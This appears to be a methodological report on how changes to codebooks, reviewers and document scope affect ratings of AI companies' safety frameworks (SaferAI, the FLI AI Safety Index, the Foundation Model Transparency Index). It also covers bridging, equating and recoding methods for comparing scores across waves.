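Seven parts of a codebook can change between waves. The table shows how changing each would affect the results Stelling and colleagues published for SaferAI, with all twelve frameworks held fixed. The figures follow from their published scores and weights.

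| What changes | Example | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Drop the criterion on a fully numerical risk tolerance, where every developer scores 0% | Meta gains about 1 point, Cohere about 0.1 |
| Scale anchors | Give a bare mention 0% instead of 10% | Cohere loses about 3 of its 8 points, Anthropic about 1 of its 34 |
| Weights | Cut governance from 25% to 10% and raise the other three dimensions to 30% | Anthropic falls from 34% to 31%, and OpenAI overtakes it at 33% |
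| Aggregation | Score each framework by its weakest dimension instead of the average | Anthropic gets 21% and OpenAI 28% |
| Documents admitted | Credit research papers as well as frameworks | Developers that publish a lot of research gain most |
| Reviewers | Replace a lenient coder with a strict one | Scores fall wherever the strict coder reads |
| Developers covered | Leave out the three lowest scorers | The median rises from 18% to 20%, though no developer's score changes |

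Dropping a criterion on which everyone scores zero helps some developers more than others. Meta scores 75%, 10% and 0% on the three criteria that define risk tolerance, and dropping the third raises its average from 28% to 42.5%. Cohere scores 10%, 0% and 0%, so its average rises only from 3% to 5%. Adding a criterion that nobody meets lowers the averages, and the developers with the highest scores lose the most points.

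Aggregation rules, which combine criterion scores into a total, are easy to overlook. For a few criteria, Stelling and colleagues take the higher of two scores instead of averaging them, so that a developer can earn credit either for its own safeguards or for strong outside verification. Anthropic scores 40% for its own security measures and 25% for outside verification of them, so its combined score is 40%. Averaging the two would give 32.5%.

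Changing the list of developers affects only medians, ranks and other group figures, as long as coders score each framework against a fixed standard. If coders grade developers against one another, adding a strong developer can lower the others' scores.

### SaferAI's change of documents

Stelling and colleagues gave three reasons for narrowing SaferAI's scope from all public documents in 2024 to frameworks alone in 2025. Larger companies publish more, so a wide scope would favour them. Model cards differ in depth, even between models from the same company. A research paper describes what a company did once, whereas a framework describes what it has committed to keep doing.

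Red-teaming is one example of what the narrower scope excludes. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic researchers described having testers try to make a model behave badly in open-ended conversations. Stelling and colleagues cite the paper and question whether such work should still earn credit if the current framework doesn't mention it. Under their rule it earns none, and Anthropic scores 0% for internal testing that looks for unknown risks. If a coder had given the paper 50%, Anthropic's total would have been 1.75 points higher.

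These are good reasons for the new scope, and the 2025 scores are probably fairer between companies than the 2024 ones. But the effect of the change depends on how much each company had published outside its framework, so it probably differs between companies. Subtracting the same number of points from every 2024 score would therefore not make the two waves comparable.

### Two editions of the SaferAI study

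In an earlier edition of the 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues wrote that they "keep our methodology fixed" so that readers could track each company on each criterion as it updated its framework. The March 2026 edition has slightly different results.

| | Earlier edition | March 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest totals | 8% and 35% | 8% and 34% |
| Median | 18.5% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 52% | 54% in the main results, 51% in the abstract |

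The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary developer that matched the best score of any real developer on every criterion.

Both editions include the full table of scores for the 780 developer-criterion pairs, and 759 of the scores are the same. Of the 21 that differ, 14 are lower in the March edition and 7 are higher. Fifteen of the changes concern governance, and none concerns risk identification.

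Both editions use the same 65 criteria with only small edits, such as "assurance processes" for "assurance properties", so differences in the criteria don't account for the changes. One weight is listed as 35% in the earlier edition and 60% in the March edition, but the subtotals in both fit only 60%, so the 35% was a misprint.

Revisions to the frameworks explain few of the score changes, if any. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues list the criteria on which those revisions lowered the two developers' scores. None of those scores differs between the editions, so the earlier edition probably already took the new texts into account. Fifteen of the 21 changes are in the scores of seven other developers. Anthropic and Microsoft published new versions in February 2026, but the March edition still scores their old ones.

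That leaves the coders' judgements as the main cause. The table shows eleven of the 21 changes.

| Criterion | Developer | Earlier edition | March 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy to halt development if safeguards fall short | Meta | 75% | 50% |
| | OpenAI | 25% | 50% |
| Named owners for every key risk | xAI | 75% | 25% |
| Procedures for escalating incidents | Anthropic | 75% | 50% |
| | G42 | 75% | 50% |
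| | OpenAI | 50% | 25% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft | 75% | 50% |
| | G42 | 50% | 25% |
| | Google DeepMind | 25% | 10% |
| Sharing information with peers and governments | Google DeepMind | 10% | 50% |
| External audit | OpenAI | 75% | 50% |

The policy to halt development is the closest of the 65 criteria to what most readers mean by a binding commitment. Meta scored 50 points higher than OpenAI on this criterion in the earlier edition, and the two are level in the March edition, although neither company's text had changed. Anyone who mistook the two editions for two scoring waves would conclude that Meta had weakened its promise to stop and OpenAI had strengthened its own.

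Some of the changes seem to come from a stricter reading of a criterion rather than a reassessment of one framework. All three changes on incident procedures and all three on internal audit lower the score by one step. Comments in the March edition suggest why the audit scores fell. Stelling and colleagues note there that G42's audits verify compliance with its policy, which is different from assessing whether its controls work, and that it is unclear whether Microsoft's audits do more. A coder who draws that distinction will give lower scores under the same written criterion. The distinction is sensible, and the March scores may well be more valid than the earlier ones, but they still reflect a change in how the frameworks were scored.

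Most of these changes barely affect the totals. OpenAI's scores on four criteria changed by 15 to 25 points each, but the changes almost cancel out and lower its total by less than 0.1 points. Anthropic's scores also changed on four criteria, lowering its total by about 0.2 points, which rounding turned into a drop from 35% to 34%. The largest net change was about one point, for G42. So a one-point difference between two SaferAI totals is not evidence that a framework changed, and the score on a single criterion can move by 50 points for reasons unrelated to the framework's text.

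The rise in the peer ceiling from 52% to 54% came from an arithmetic error. The ceiling is the average of four dimension ceilings. For risk analysis and evaluation, the best scores on the individual criteria combine to 39%, but the earlier edition printed 30%, which was Meta's score and the highest of any single developer. The abstract of the March edition appears to repeat the mistake with OpenAI's 28%, which gives 51%. With 39% throughout, the other printed figures would give a ceiling of 54.5% in the earlier edition and 53.75% in the March one. Best practice across the industry therefore did not improve between the editions, despite the rise in the headline figures, and the small fall in the corrected ceiling comes from stricter scores on internal audit.

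The scores changed between editions even though the codebook and research group stayed the same and little time had passed. Scores from a new team a year later would probably differ more. Outsiders can find the changes only because Stelling and colleagues published every score, with a rationale, in both editions.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel grades companies on their conduct as well as their frameworks, is in its fourth edition. Stelling and colleagues give 33 indicators for the Summer 2025 edition. The list grew to 35 in the edition published that winter (*AI Safety Index*, 2025) and to 37 in the one published in July 2026 (*AI Safety Index*, 2026).

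| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 indicators | 6 indicators |
| Current harms | 7 | 9 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | 10 |
| Companies | 8 | 9 (Mistral added) |
| Reviewers | 8 | 7 |
| Evidence collected until | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Companies that answered the survey | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai |

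Both editions use the same grading rule. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator and gives a company one letter grade per domain, based on an absolute standard rather than a comparison with the other companies. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages them. It keeps individual grades confidential.

The Future of Life Institute treats the editions of its report as comparable. In the 2026 edition, it writes that "holding its indicators largely stable across iterations" allows the report to track how each company's practices evolve, and it prints an arrow next to companies whose letter grade has changed since the winter edition. All 35 indicators from the winter edition do carry over, but the indicators are only one part of the codebook.

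The panel changed as well. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left after the winter edition, Robert Trager joined, and six reviewers served on both panels. Suppose the two who left had graded every company a full letter higher than their colleagues, and the newcomer graded like the rest. The change of panel alone would then have lowered every company's score by 0.25. Six of the eight companies graded in both editions moved by less than that. The other two were xAI, which fell from 1.17 to 0.65, and DeepSeek, which fell from 1.02 to 0.47. A full letter is a large gap between experts, and the two who left were probably not lenient towards everyone. But because the individual grades are confidential, nobody outside the Institute can calculate the effect of the change.

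Converting scores to letter grades can also make small changes look larger. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so it has a C and a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it has no arrow.

Current harms is the only domain with new indicators, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on military use of AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got better grades than in the winter, Meta and DeepSeek got worse ones, and Google DeepMind and xAI stayed the same. Each reviewer gave a single grade for all nine indicators, so it isn't possible to tell how much the new ones contributed. If the Institute published a grade for each indicator, readers could leave out the two new ones and compare the rest.

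The industry's mean overall score fell from 1.56 to 1.27. Among the eight companies in both editions it fell only to 1.39, so the addition of Mistral, which scored 0.33, accounts for about two-fifths of the fall.

Some indicators change while keeping the same name. One is whether a company took part in the Institute's survey. xAI answered in the winter but not in 2026, and Meta answered in 2026 but not in the winter. Over the same period, xAI's grade for information sharing fell from C to D, and Meta's rose from D- to D+. Other evidence also influenced those grades, but survey participation affects the result twice, as an indicator and as a source of evidence for other indicators. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence from October 2025, so no edition before then could have included it.

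The Safety Frameworks domain, the part of the index closest to commitment strength, also depends on SaferAI. Its four indicators have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, and Stelling and colleagues note that the Institute uses SaferAI's ratings as evidence for the domain. When SaferAI narrowed its scope to frameworks, the evidence the Institute's reviewers received changed, even though the Institute had revised nothing.

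### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has had both a scoring wave with fixed indicators and a wave with revised ones. It measures what developers disclose about their models, not the strength of their commitments. In the first edition, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average score was 37.

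For the second edition, in May 2024, the team kept the same 100 indicators so that readers could compare the results directly. The average rose to 58, but much of the gain came from a change in how the researchers collected evidence. In 2023 they had searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, and in doing so developers disclosed new information on about 17 indicators each, on average. That information did become public, so the gain in transparency was real. The number of developers also rose from ten to fourteen.

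The 2025 edition revised the indicators, adding some on how developers acquire data, how people use the models and how developers monitor them. The list of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI scored for the first time. The average score fell 18 points to about 40, which the researchers presented as a deterioration since 2024. They may be right about the direction, but the drop combines at least three things: changes in what companies disclose, harder or different questions, and a different set of companies. An average for the companies in both editions, using only the indicators that did not change, would be much better evidence of decline.

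### The case for a frozen codebook

If the codebook stays the same, researchers can rule out codebook revision as the reason a score changed. This matters most when a score falls, because a developer scored under a new codebook can blame the revision, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is right. Under an unchanged codebook, the developer has to argue about its own text, or at least about how coders read it.

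Freezing the codebook also gives developers a fixed target. Stelling and colleagues suggested improvements for every developer on every criterion. A company that spends a year acting on them and then gets a lower score because the criteria changed has little reason to try again.

Revision also tends to push scores down. Researchers are more likely to drop a criterion once everyone meets it, because it no longer separates good frameworks from bad ones, and more likely to add one after something has gone wrong. Together, these changes replace easy points with hard ones. An industry's scores on a regularly revised index could therefore fall steadily even if every framework stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute's two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, both cover subjects on which companies had recently been criticized.

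Freezing the codebook can also preserve criteria that look useless today. For example, all twelve developers score 0% on a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Keeping that criterion lets a team record when a developer first makes the commitment, even though dropping it would shorten the codebook.

### The case for revising

The main argument against freezing a codebook is that standards for a good framework change. Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on practices in older industries and acknowledge that managing AI risk well may require approaches that don't yet exist. If developers invent a better way to bind themselves, they will get no credit for it under a frozen codebook, and a developer that replaces an old mechanism with the better one may even score lower.

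New risks raise the same problem. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all banned military applications, gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. An index written before that change would have had no separate indicator for it, so its grades might have stayed stable even though policies that many readers care about had changed.

A fixed, public checklist also encourages developers to write their frameworks to fit it. Stelling and colleagues warn that rating frameworks could encourage "safetywashing", in which companies look safer than they are. A developer can easily copy the wording that scores well on each criterion. As more developers do this, scores will rise and will measure how well developers know the codebook rather than the strength of their commitments. Changing the criteria makes this harder, though developers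 could adapt to the new ones too.

Finally, some codebooks contain errors, such as giving credit for audits that check only paperwork, and freezing a codebook preserves its errors.

### Freezing part of the codebook

Finding out whether Anthropic's promises are weaker than in 2024 requires scoring both years by the same standard, while judging whether they are good enough today requires today's standard. Most published indices use a single number for both purposes.

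A better arrangement is to freeze a core of criteria, with their anchors and weights, and to report new criteria separately until the next full revision. The core should cover the features that make a promise binding whatever risk it covers, such as a strong verb, a trigger that outsiders can check, a stated consequence and limits on who can waive it. New risks then mostly affect the additional criteria, because a promise about military use can be firm or vague in the same ways as a promise about biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute could do something similar by publishing one grade for the winter's 35 indicators and another for all 37.

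For this to work, the team has to publish scores for each criterion, as SaferAI does, because they can't be recovered from an overall grade. It also has to keep the coders' scoring consistent between waves. Before each wave, the coders could rescore a few old frameworks without seeing the earlier scores, and the team could investigate any criterion on which several scores moved in the same direction. This check would probably have caught the stricter reading of internal audit in the SaferAI study before publication.

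A frozen core covers less of what matters each year. Developers may also restructure their frameworks so thoroughly that a core criterion no longer applies. For example, a criterion on whether each threshold has matching safeguards can't be applied to a framework without thresholds. The team will eventually have to replace the core, and it will then need a way to connect the old scores with the new ones.

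## Bridging old and new scores with texts coded both ways

Researchers who replace a codebook can keep their old scores usable by bridging. Coders score some texts under both codebooks, and the researchers use the paired scores to work out how to convert old scores into new ones. They can then convert the scores of texts coded only under the old codebook. In the notation introduced earlier, a converted score estimates S(old text, new codebook).

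### The procedure

1. Choose an overlap set, the texts that coders will score under both codebooks. It should cover the full range of old scores and include texts with different strengths, such as one with firm thresholds and weak governance and another with the reverse.
2. Code each text under both codebooks. Half the coders should start with the old one and half with the new one, because a coder who has just scored a text under one set of rules will remember the result.
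3. Estimate a conversion. The simplest is a straight line, new score = a + b × old score.
4. Apply the conversion to the remaining old scores.
5. Report the error, measured on texts that played no part in estimating the conversion.

To convert scores published in 2024, a team should pair those published scores with new ones in step 2. The conversion then also accounts for any difference between the 2024 coders and the current ones. If the current coders instead rescore the texts with the old codebook, the team learns the effect of the written rules alone.

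The link between two waves doesn't have to consist of whole texts.

| Type of link | What stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text overlap | Some complete frameworks, which coders score under both codebooks | Few frameworks exist |
| Anchor criteria | Some criteria, which appear in both codebooks with the same wording and scale | Coders may start to read them differently |
| Invented passages | Short texts that the team writes and every wave scores | They lack the context of a real framework |

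### A worked example

Suppose the overlap set contains four texts, A to D. Their old scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and their new scores are 8, 14, 20 and 26. Ten points on the old scale correspond to six on the new one, so:

new score = 2 + 0.6 × old score

The formula fits all four texts exactly, so a team that stopped here might report zero error. A fifth text, E, scores 30 under the old codebook and 12 under the new one, but the formula predicts 20. Text E has detailed thresholds and safeguards but almost nothing on governance, which the new codebook gives more weight.

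| Text | Old score | New score | Prediction from A to D | Prediction from all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 8 | 7.4 |
| B | 20 | 14 | 14 | 12.8 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 20 | 18.2 |
| D | 40 | 26 | 26 | 23.5 |
| E | 30 | 12 | 20 | 18.2 |

Refitting the line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, gives new score = 2 + 0.54 × old score. No text now falls exactly on the line, and the typical error is about 4 points.

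Texts C and E both scored 30 under the old codebook, but one scores 20 and the other 12 under the new one. A formula that uses only the old total must give them the same converted score, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Coding more texts both ways would estimate the line more precisely but would not remove this error. Dropping E as an outlier would restore the perfect fit but hide that the new codebook affects some texts more than others. If the team has separate governance scores, it is better to convert each dimension on its own and then combine the results using the new weights.

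The error in converting one more text is larger than the 4-point figure, because the position of the line is also uncertain. A text with an old score of 30 converts to 18, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. Because the estimate uses only five texts, the 95% range runs from about 4 to 32. Averages convert more precisely. The standard error for the mean of twelve further texts would be about 2 points if their average old score matched that of the overlap set. A team could therefore have enough data to compare industry averages across two waves but not individual developers.

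An old score of 50 is outside the overlap set, which stops at 40. The formula from four texts converts it to 32 and the formula from five to 29, but both assume the relationship stays linear above 40. The line could flatten there if, for example, the new codebook requires outside verification for any high score. The team should code a text near 50 both ways or leave that score unconverted.

### Death certificates coded twice

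The best-documented precedent comes from US death statistics. The United States classifies causes of death using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and it switched from the ninth revision to the tenth for deaths from 1999 onwards. To measure the effect of the switch, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, used death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths (80%) again under ICD-10.

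The conversion for each cause of death is a ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.6982, because ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions, which are then counted as the cause of death instead. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives 64,144, so the real fall was about 0.7%, and the change in coding rules produced almost all of the recorded drop.

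A ratio can go out of date when the texts change. The one for Alzheimer's disease was 1.5536, mainly because ICD-10 includes terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" that ICD-9 put in another category. Doctors wrote such terms more often each year, so Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio would be at least 1.69 on 1998 data and might reach 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999. Developers also change how they write, so a conversion estimated on frameworks from 2023 and 2024 may not suit those written to comply with California's Act.

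A change in how coders interpret a rule can also make a ratio outdated. When ICD-10 was first applied, a death counted as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate explicitly mentioned a motor vehicle, which gave a ratio of 0.8527. US officials then decided to also count accidents on a highway or road, and the ratio rose to 0.9754. A team that settles a disputed reading of its codebook after building a bridge has to check the bridge again.

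CDC, the US public health agency, warns that the ratios may not suit figures for a single age group, race or sex, because the mix of causes differs between groups. Similarly, a conversion estimated mainly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks may not suit Cohere's or Magic's, which score far lower.

### Anchor criteria and educational tests

Testing programmes have to separate the same two effects whenever they write a new version of an exam. Kolen (2025) describes a 40-question test on which the average rises from 27 in one year to 30 in another, with different questions each time. The questions may have been easier, the students better, or both, and the averages alone aren't enough to tell which. For framework scores, the texts correspond to the students and the criteria to the questions.

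In common-item equating, two versions of a test share some questions, called an anchor. If later students score higher overall but no better on the anchor, the other questions on their version are probably easier.

The anchor is the set of criteria that the team leaves unchanged when it revises the codebook. Suppose the average score falls from 30 to 24 between two waves, while the average on the anchor criteria stays at 28. The fall then probably comes from the new criteria, not from weaker texts. This inference assumes that anchor scores and total scores are related in the same way in both waves. If developers had weakened only the provisions that the other criteria cover, the anchor scores would not show it.

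Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a chapter in a reference work on educational measurement, recommends that the anchor represent the whole test. A long-standing rule is that it should contain at least 20 questions or 20% of the total. For SaferAI's 65 criteria, that would be either 20 criteria, almost a third of the total, or 13. A team should spread the anchor criteria across the four dimensions, since an anchor without governance criteria would provide no information about a text like E.

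The Future of Life Institute's 35 unchanged indicators would be ample for linking old and new scores, but outsiders can't use them without a grade for each indicator. Identical wording also doesn't guarantee consistent scoring, since SaferAI interpreted internal audit more strictly in the second edition of its study.

The Tucker method, a common way to adjust for differences between groups, assumes that the average total for a given anchor score is the same in both groups. In the simulations in *A Comparison of Four Linear Equating Methods* (2013), it was less accurate than three alternatives when the groups differed, but its adjustment varied least from sample to sample. That stability is useful to framework scorers because they have few texts, but the lower accuracy is a drawback because the texts also change between waves.

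Equating must also work in both directions, and the least-squares line in the worked example does not. It converts an old score of 40 to 23.5. A line fitted the other way, to predict old scores from new ones, converts 23.5 back to only 36.5, because least squares pulls extreme scores towards the average. The alternative is to match the means and standard deviations of the two sets of scores:

new score = mean of new scores + (SD of new scores ÷ SD of old scores) × (old score − mean of old scores)

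With the five texts, this formula converts 40 to 24.7, and reversing it converts 24.7 back to 40. Least squares is better for estimating what one text would have scored, and matching is better for comparing the spread of scores in two waves.

### Invented passages

A team can also write short passages, such as "We may pause training if we consider the risk unacceptable", for coders to score in every wave. The passages never change, so any change in their scores must come from the codebook or the coders.

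The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which rates countries' political institutions, uses shared material of this kind. Because its experts can interpret the same rating scale differently, some, called bridge coders, rate more than one country over a period of years. Experts also rate short descriptions of hypothetical cases. A statistical model uses the overlapping ratings to estimate how strict each expert is and adjusts the country scores accordingly. This method corrects mainly for differences between coders, which framework scorers also need to measure.

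Invented texts can also extend the range of an overlap set. For example, an invented framework that reached SaferAI's peer ceiling would score 20 points more than any real one. Coding it under both codebooks could help a team convert scores for frameworks stronger than any that exist.

Coders may recognise the passages from an earlier wave. A short passage also leaves out sentences elsewhere in the framework that might qualify its promise, such as Anthropic's old warning that it could drop key commitments if competitors made none. If the coders are language models, the team should keep some passages unpublished to keep them out of training data.

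### Conditions for bridging AI safety frameworks

Moses lists six requirements for equating two tests:

- They measure the same thing.
- Test takers sit them under the same conditions.
- Their scores are equally reliable, and highly so.
- It makes no difference to a test taker which one they take.
- The conversion is the same for every group.
- The conversion works in both directions.

Real tests rarely meet these ideals in full. When two tests fall well short, a conversion can still link their scores, but Moses cautions that it may hold only for the group and conditions used to derive it. Two commitment-strength codebooks could rarely support more than this weaker kind of link.

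One obstacle is the small number of texts. The twelve developers with frameworks had published about thirty versions by the end of July 2026. A team that coded one framework per developer would have only 12 texts, and Anderson and colleagues generally withheld any ratio based on fewer than 20 deaths.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether two codebooks agree well enough to convert scores between them. According to Moses, some specialists accept a conversion between different tests only if the scores correlate at 0.866 or higher. At that level, knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. The correlation in the worked example is just above this threshold, at 0.868, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only five texts.

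| Texts coded both ways | 95% range for the true correlation if the measured one is 0.868 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.06 to 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.59 to 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.74 to 0.94 |

Even thirty texts would leave the true correlation on either side of the limit.

The table also assumes that the texts are independent, and they aren't. Nine of the roughly thirty versions are Anthropic's, and some of these, such as versions 3.0 and 3.1, are so similar that coding both adds little information. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent texts with a standard formula:

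effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of related texts and r is the correlation between their conversion errors. If r is 0.9, Anthropic's nine versions count as 9 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.1, independent texts. Frameworks from different developers overlap too. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve developers monitor two to four types of risk, drawn from much the same list.

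The lack of variation is an even bigger problem for single criteria. All twelve developers score 0% or 10% on having a process to discover new types of risk. A team can't estimate how higher scores on that criterion convert from the old codebook to the new one when every text is at the bottom of the scale.

Some researchers have tried to compensate for small samples by borrowing information from earlier conversions. According to an abstract in NCME's list of testing research, *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), one such method made the conversion less accurate when the new test was much harder than the old one. A heavily restructured codebook could cause the same problem.

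The most serious difficulty is that both instruments must measure the same thing. AI Lab Watch, which rates AI companies on a wide range of safety practices beyond their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues. SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. A line that correctly converts both AI Lab Watch scores into SaferAI scores would slope slightly downwards, so companies with higher scores on one scale would get lower scores on the other. More overlapping texts would only confirm that the two scores can't replace each other.

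Successive codebooks from one team are more likely to measure the same concept, but they may not. If a team moves from scoring how fully a framework covers a subject to scoring how firmly it binds the developer, a long, vague framework will lose points and a short, firm one will gain them. The conversion would then combine two different measures.

### Chained conversions

If a team revises its codebook twice, it may have to convert a 2024 score to the 2025 scale and the result to the 2026 scale. Each conversion adds its own error. If both have a standard error of 4 points, the errors are independent and a point means about the same on all three scales, the combined standard error is:

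√(4² + 4²) = √32 ≈ 5.7 points

A third conversion would raise the combined error to 6.9. The errors may not be independent, because a team that misreads a type of provision in one bridge may misread it again in the next. In the worst case, two errors of 4 add up to 8.

With a combined standard error of 5.7, a developer's score would have to change by about 11 points before the team could rule out conversion error at the usual 95% level. The median total in SaferAI's 2025 wave is 18%, so a typical framework could lose half its score and the team still couldn't rule out conversion error.

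Death statistics also have to be linked across successive revisions. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Estimates of Selected Comparability Ratios* (1980) used death certificates from 1976 to link the eighth revision of the ICD to the ninth. To compare deaths in 1975 with deaths in 2000, a researcher has to multiply by the ratios from that study and from the one linking the ninth revision to the tenth, and the result carries the errors in both.

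The remedy is to link each new wave directly to several earlier ones. Moses describes how, from 1994 to 2016, each new version of the SAT, a US university admissions test, was linked to four old ones. The extra links made it easier to spot a faulty conversion and reduced the influence of any one link. A framework team could do the same by scoring some of its 2024 texts under the 2026 codebook. A direct link with a standard error of 4 points is more precise than the chain, and combining the two could reduce the error to about 3.3 points if their errors are independent.

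### When bridging is not warranted

A team should not publish converted scores in any of these cases:

- **Only the weights or the aggregation rule changed.** If the team kept its scores for each criterion, it can calculate the old totals under the new rule exactly.
- **The codebooks measure different things.** Signs of this include a low correlation, or pairs of texts that change places by more than coding error would explain.
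- **The text is outside the range of the overlap set,** like the one with an old score of 50.
- **The list of documents changed,** as it did between SaferAI's 2024 and 2025 waves. A company's old total doesn't show how many of its points came from documents that no longer count.
- **The conversion error is larger than the change in question.** A standard error of 4 points is too large to test whether a developer's score fell by 3.

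Bridging is also unnecessary if the team can easily rescore every old text. Exam boards need conversions because last year's students can't sit this year's test, and statisticians need them because they have millions of death certificates, too many to recode. A small team can recode about thirty frameworks in full.

A conversion is still useful when the old texts are no longer available, as with the first three versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. A team that scored them while they were online but saved no copies could update those scores only by converting them. If it can't justify a conversion, it should report a break in the series.

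## Recoding past versions under the current codebook

Recoding means scoring every past version of a framework again under the current codebook. It measures S(old text, new codebook) directly for each text, whereas bridging estimates it from a sample. If the same coders score all the versions in one wave, differences between versions come from their wording or from ordinary coding error, with no conversion error.

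Recoding is often feasible for AI safety frameworks because there is little to read. Zhu's corpus has 43 framework files from twelve developers. Nine are replacements that developers uploaded under an existing label, and three are Korean-language copies of Naver's framework, which leaves 31 distinct versions. Most are short. The change-log appendix is on page 16 of Microsoft's 2026 framework and page 44 of Meta's. Scoring all 31 versions on SaferAI's 65 criteria would take 2,015 judgements, about two and a half times the 780 in SaferAI's 2025 wave.

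### Building the archive

Researchers can recode only the texts that someone has kept. For each file, Zhu recorded the developer, version label, date, source and SHA-256 hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so anyone can check whether their copy is the one the coders read. The hash doesn't show who published the file, so the archive also needs to record each file's source.

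Twelve of the 43 files came from the Wayback Machine, an online archive of web pages, rather than the developers' own sites. They include the original text of seven of the eight versions that developers later replaced without changing the label. Without those copies, a coder working in 2026 would probably have mistaken the replacement for the original.

Zhu could retrieve every known version except the three withdrawn texts of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Their absence leaves a gap only in a series that covers companion documents.

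A file's hash can change even when its wording doesn't. Microsoft's first file had rendering errors, such as "lor" for "low or", which the company fixed in a replacement. The text Zhu extracted from OpenAI's original April 2025 file repeats one claim because the PDF has a duplicate text layer. A language model counting commitments in that text could count the claim twice. Coders should check the extracted text against the page before scoring it.

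Automated trackers of company policies are a poor substitute for an archive like this. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial tracker, logged an update to Meta's framework on 23 July 2026, but only a related-news headline had changed. By October, it had counted 28 versions of the framework, whereas Zhu found two versions and one replacement. Researchers can still use alerts to know when to save a new copy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the non-profit Midas Project describes its Watchtower dashboard, which specifically tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

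### Files replaced under the same label

Zhu lists sixteen differences between the nine replacement files and the texts they replaced, and judges only two material, both in the copy of Meta's framework from March 2025.

One edit narrowed the statement of scope by removing the words "match or" from the original text (Meta, 2025). It reduced the reach of all 49 commitments that Zhu traced from version 1.1 without changing their wording. A coder who scored the commitments one by one would give the two copies almost the same total. To capture the change, a codebook needs a criterion for which models the framework covers.

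The other material difference is that Meta changed the trigger for its promise not to release a high-risk model. The original's table of thresholds already used the new wording, "threat scenario", so Meta may have edited the main text to match the table. Anyone recoding the original has to decide which of its two wordings was in force.

Readers can't identify a copy from its version label alone. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a plain-text copy of Meta's framework marked "Version 1.1". This copy must be the original because it includes "match or" and the term "internal deployment", which Meta later changed to "closed deployment". But it omits most footnotes, so a coder would still need the full file.

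The simplest remedy is to treat each materially changed replacement as a separate version. Meta's series would then have three points instead of two: February 2025, March 2025 and April 2026. The March 2025 date is approximate because the first archived copy of a file shows only that the developer had changed it by then.

### Hindsight

Coders who recode a 2023 text in 2026 know what the developer did afterwards. Someone who knows that Anthropic later dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally might read the original promise as hollow and score it too low. Someone else might score it too high because it looks firm beside later versions. Hindsight probably matters least for grammatical rules, such as whether a sentence contains "will", and most for judgements such as whether outsiders could check a trigger.

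Blind coding reduces the problem. The team should remove company names, dates and version labels, replace terms that would identify the developer, such as "ASL-3" or "Critical Capability Level", with neutral ones, and shuffle the texts. Experienced coders will still recognise some passages, and so may language models, whose training data can include the frameworks and news about them. After scoring, the team can ask each coder to guess the developer and the year. If coders who guess correctly give systematically different scores, the masking has not worked well enough.

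Zhu's blind recoding hid the earlier codes from the models but not the developers or the dates. It therefore tests whether the coding is consistent but provides no evidence about whether hindsight affected it.

Coders comparing two versions could also work without knowing which came first. A change they mark as strengthened in one order should be marked as weakened in the other. Zhu's rule breaks this symmetry because it counts mixed changes as weakened in both orders. A team that hides the order would need a separate category for mixed changes.

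### Anachronism

Today's codebooks include criteria developed after the first frameworks appeared. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the concept of these frameworks has been refined extensively since late 2023. It seems unfair to mark down a 2023 text for omitting a risk that nobody had listed at the time.

The objection is a better reason not to blame the developer than to reject the measurement. A framework with no commitment on a risk doesn't bind the developer on that risk, whatever year it was published, so a score of zero is accurate. But many readers will also take a low score as criticism of the developer. The team can therefore publish two scores, one for all current criteria and one for the criteria that existed when the developer published the framework. The two scores can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with ten equally weighted criteria.

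| Criteria | 2023 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight that existed in 2023 | 50 | 45 |
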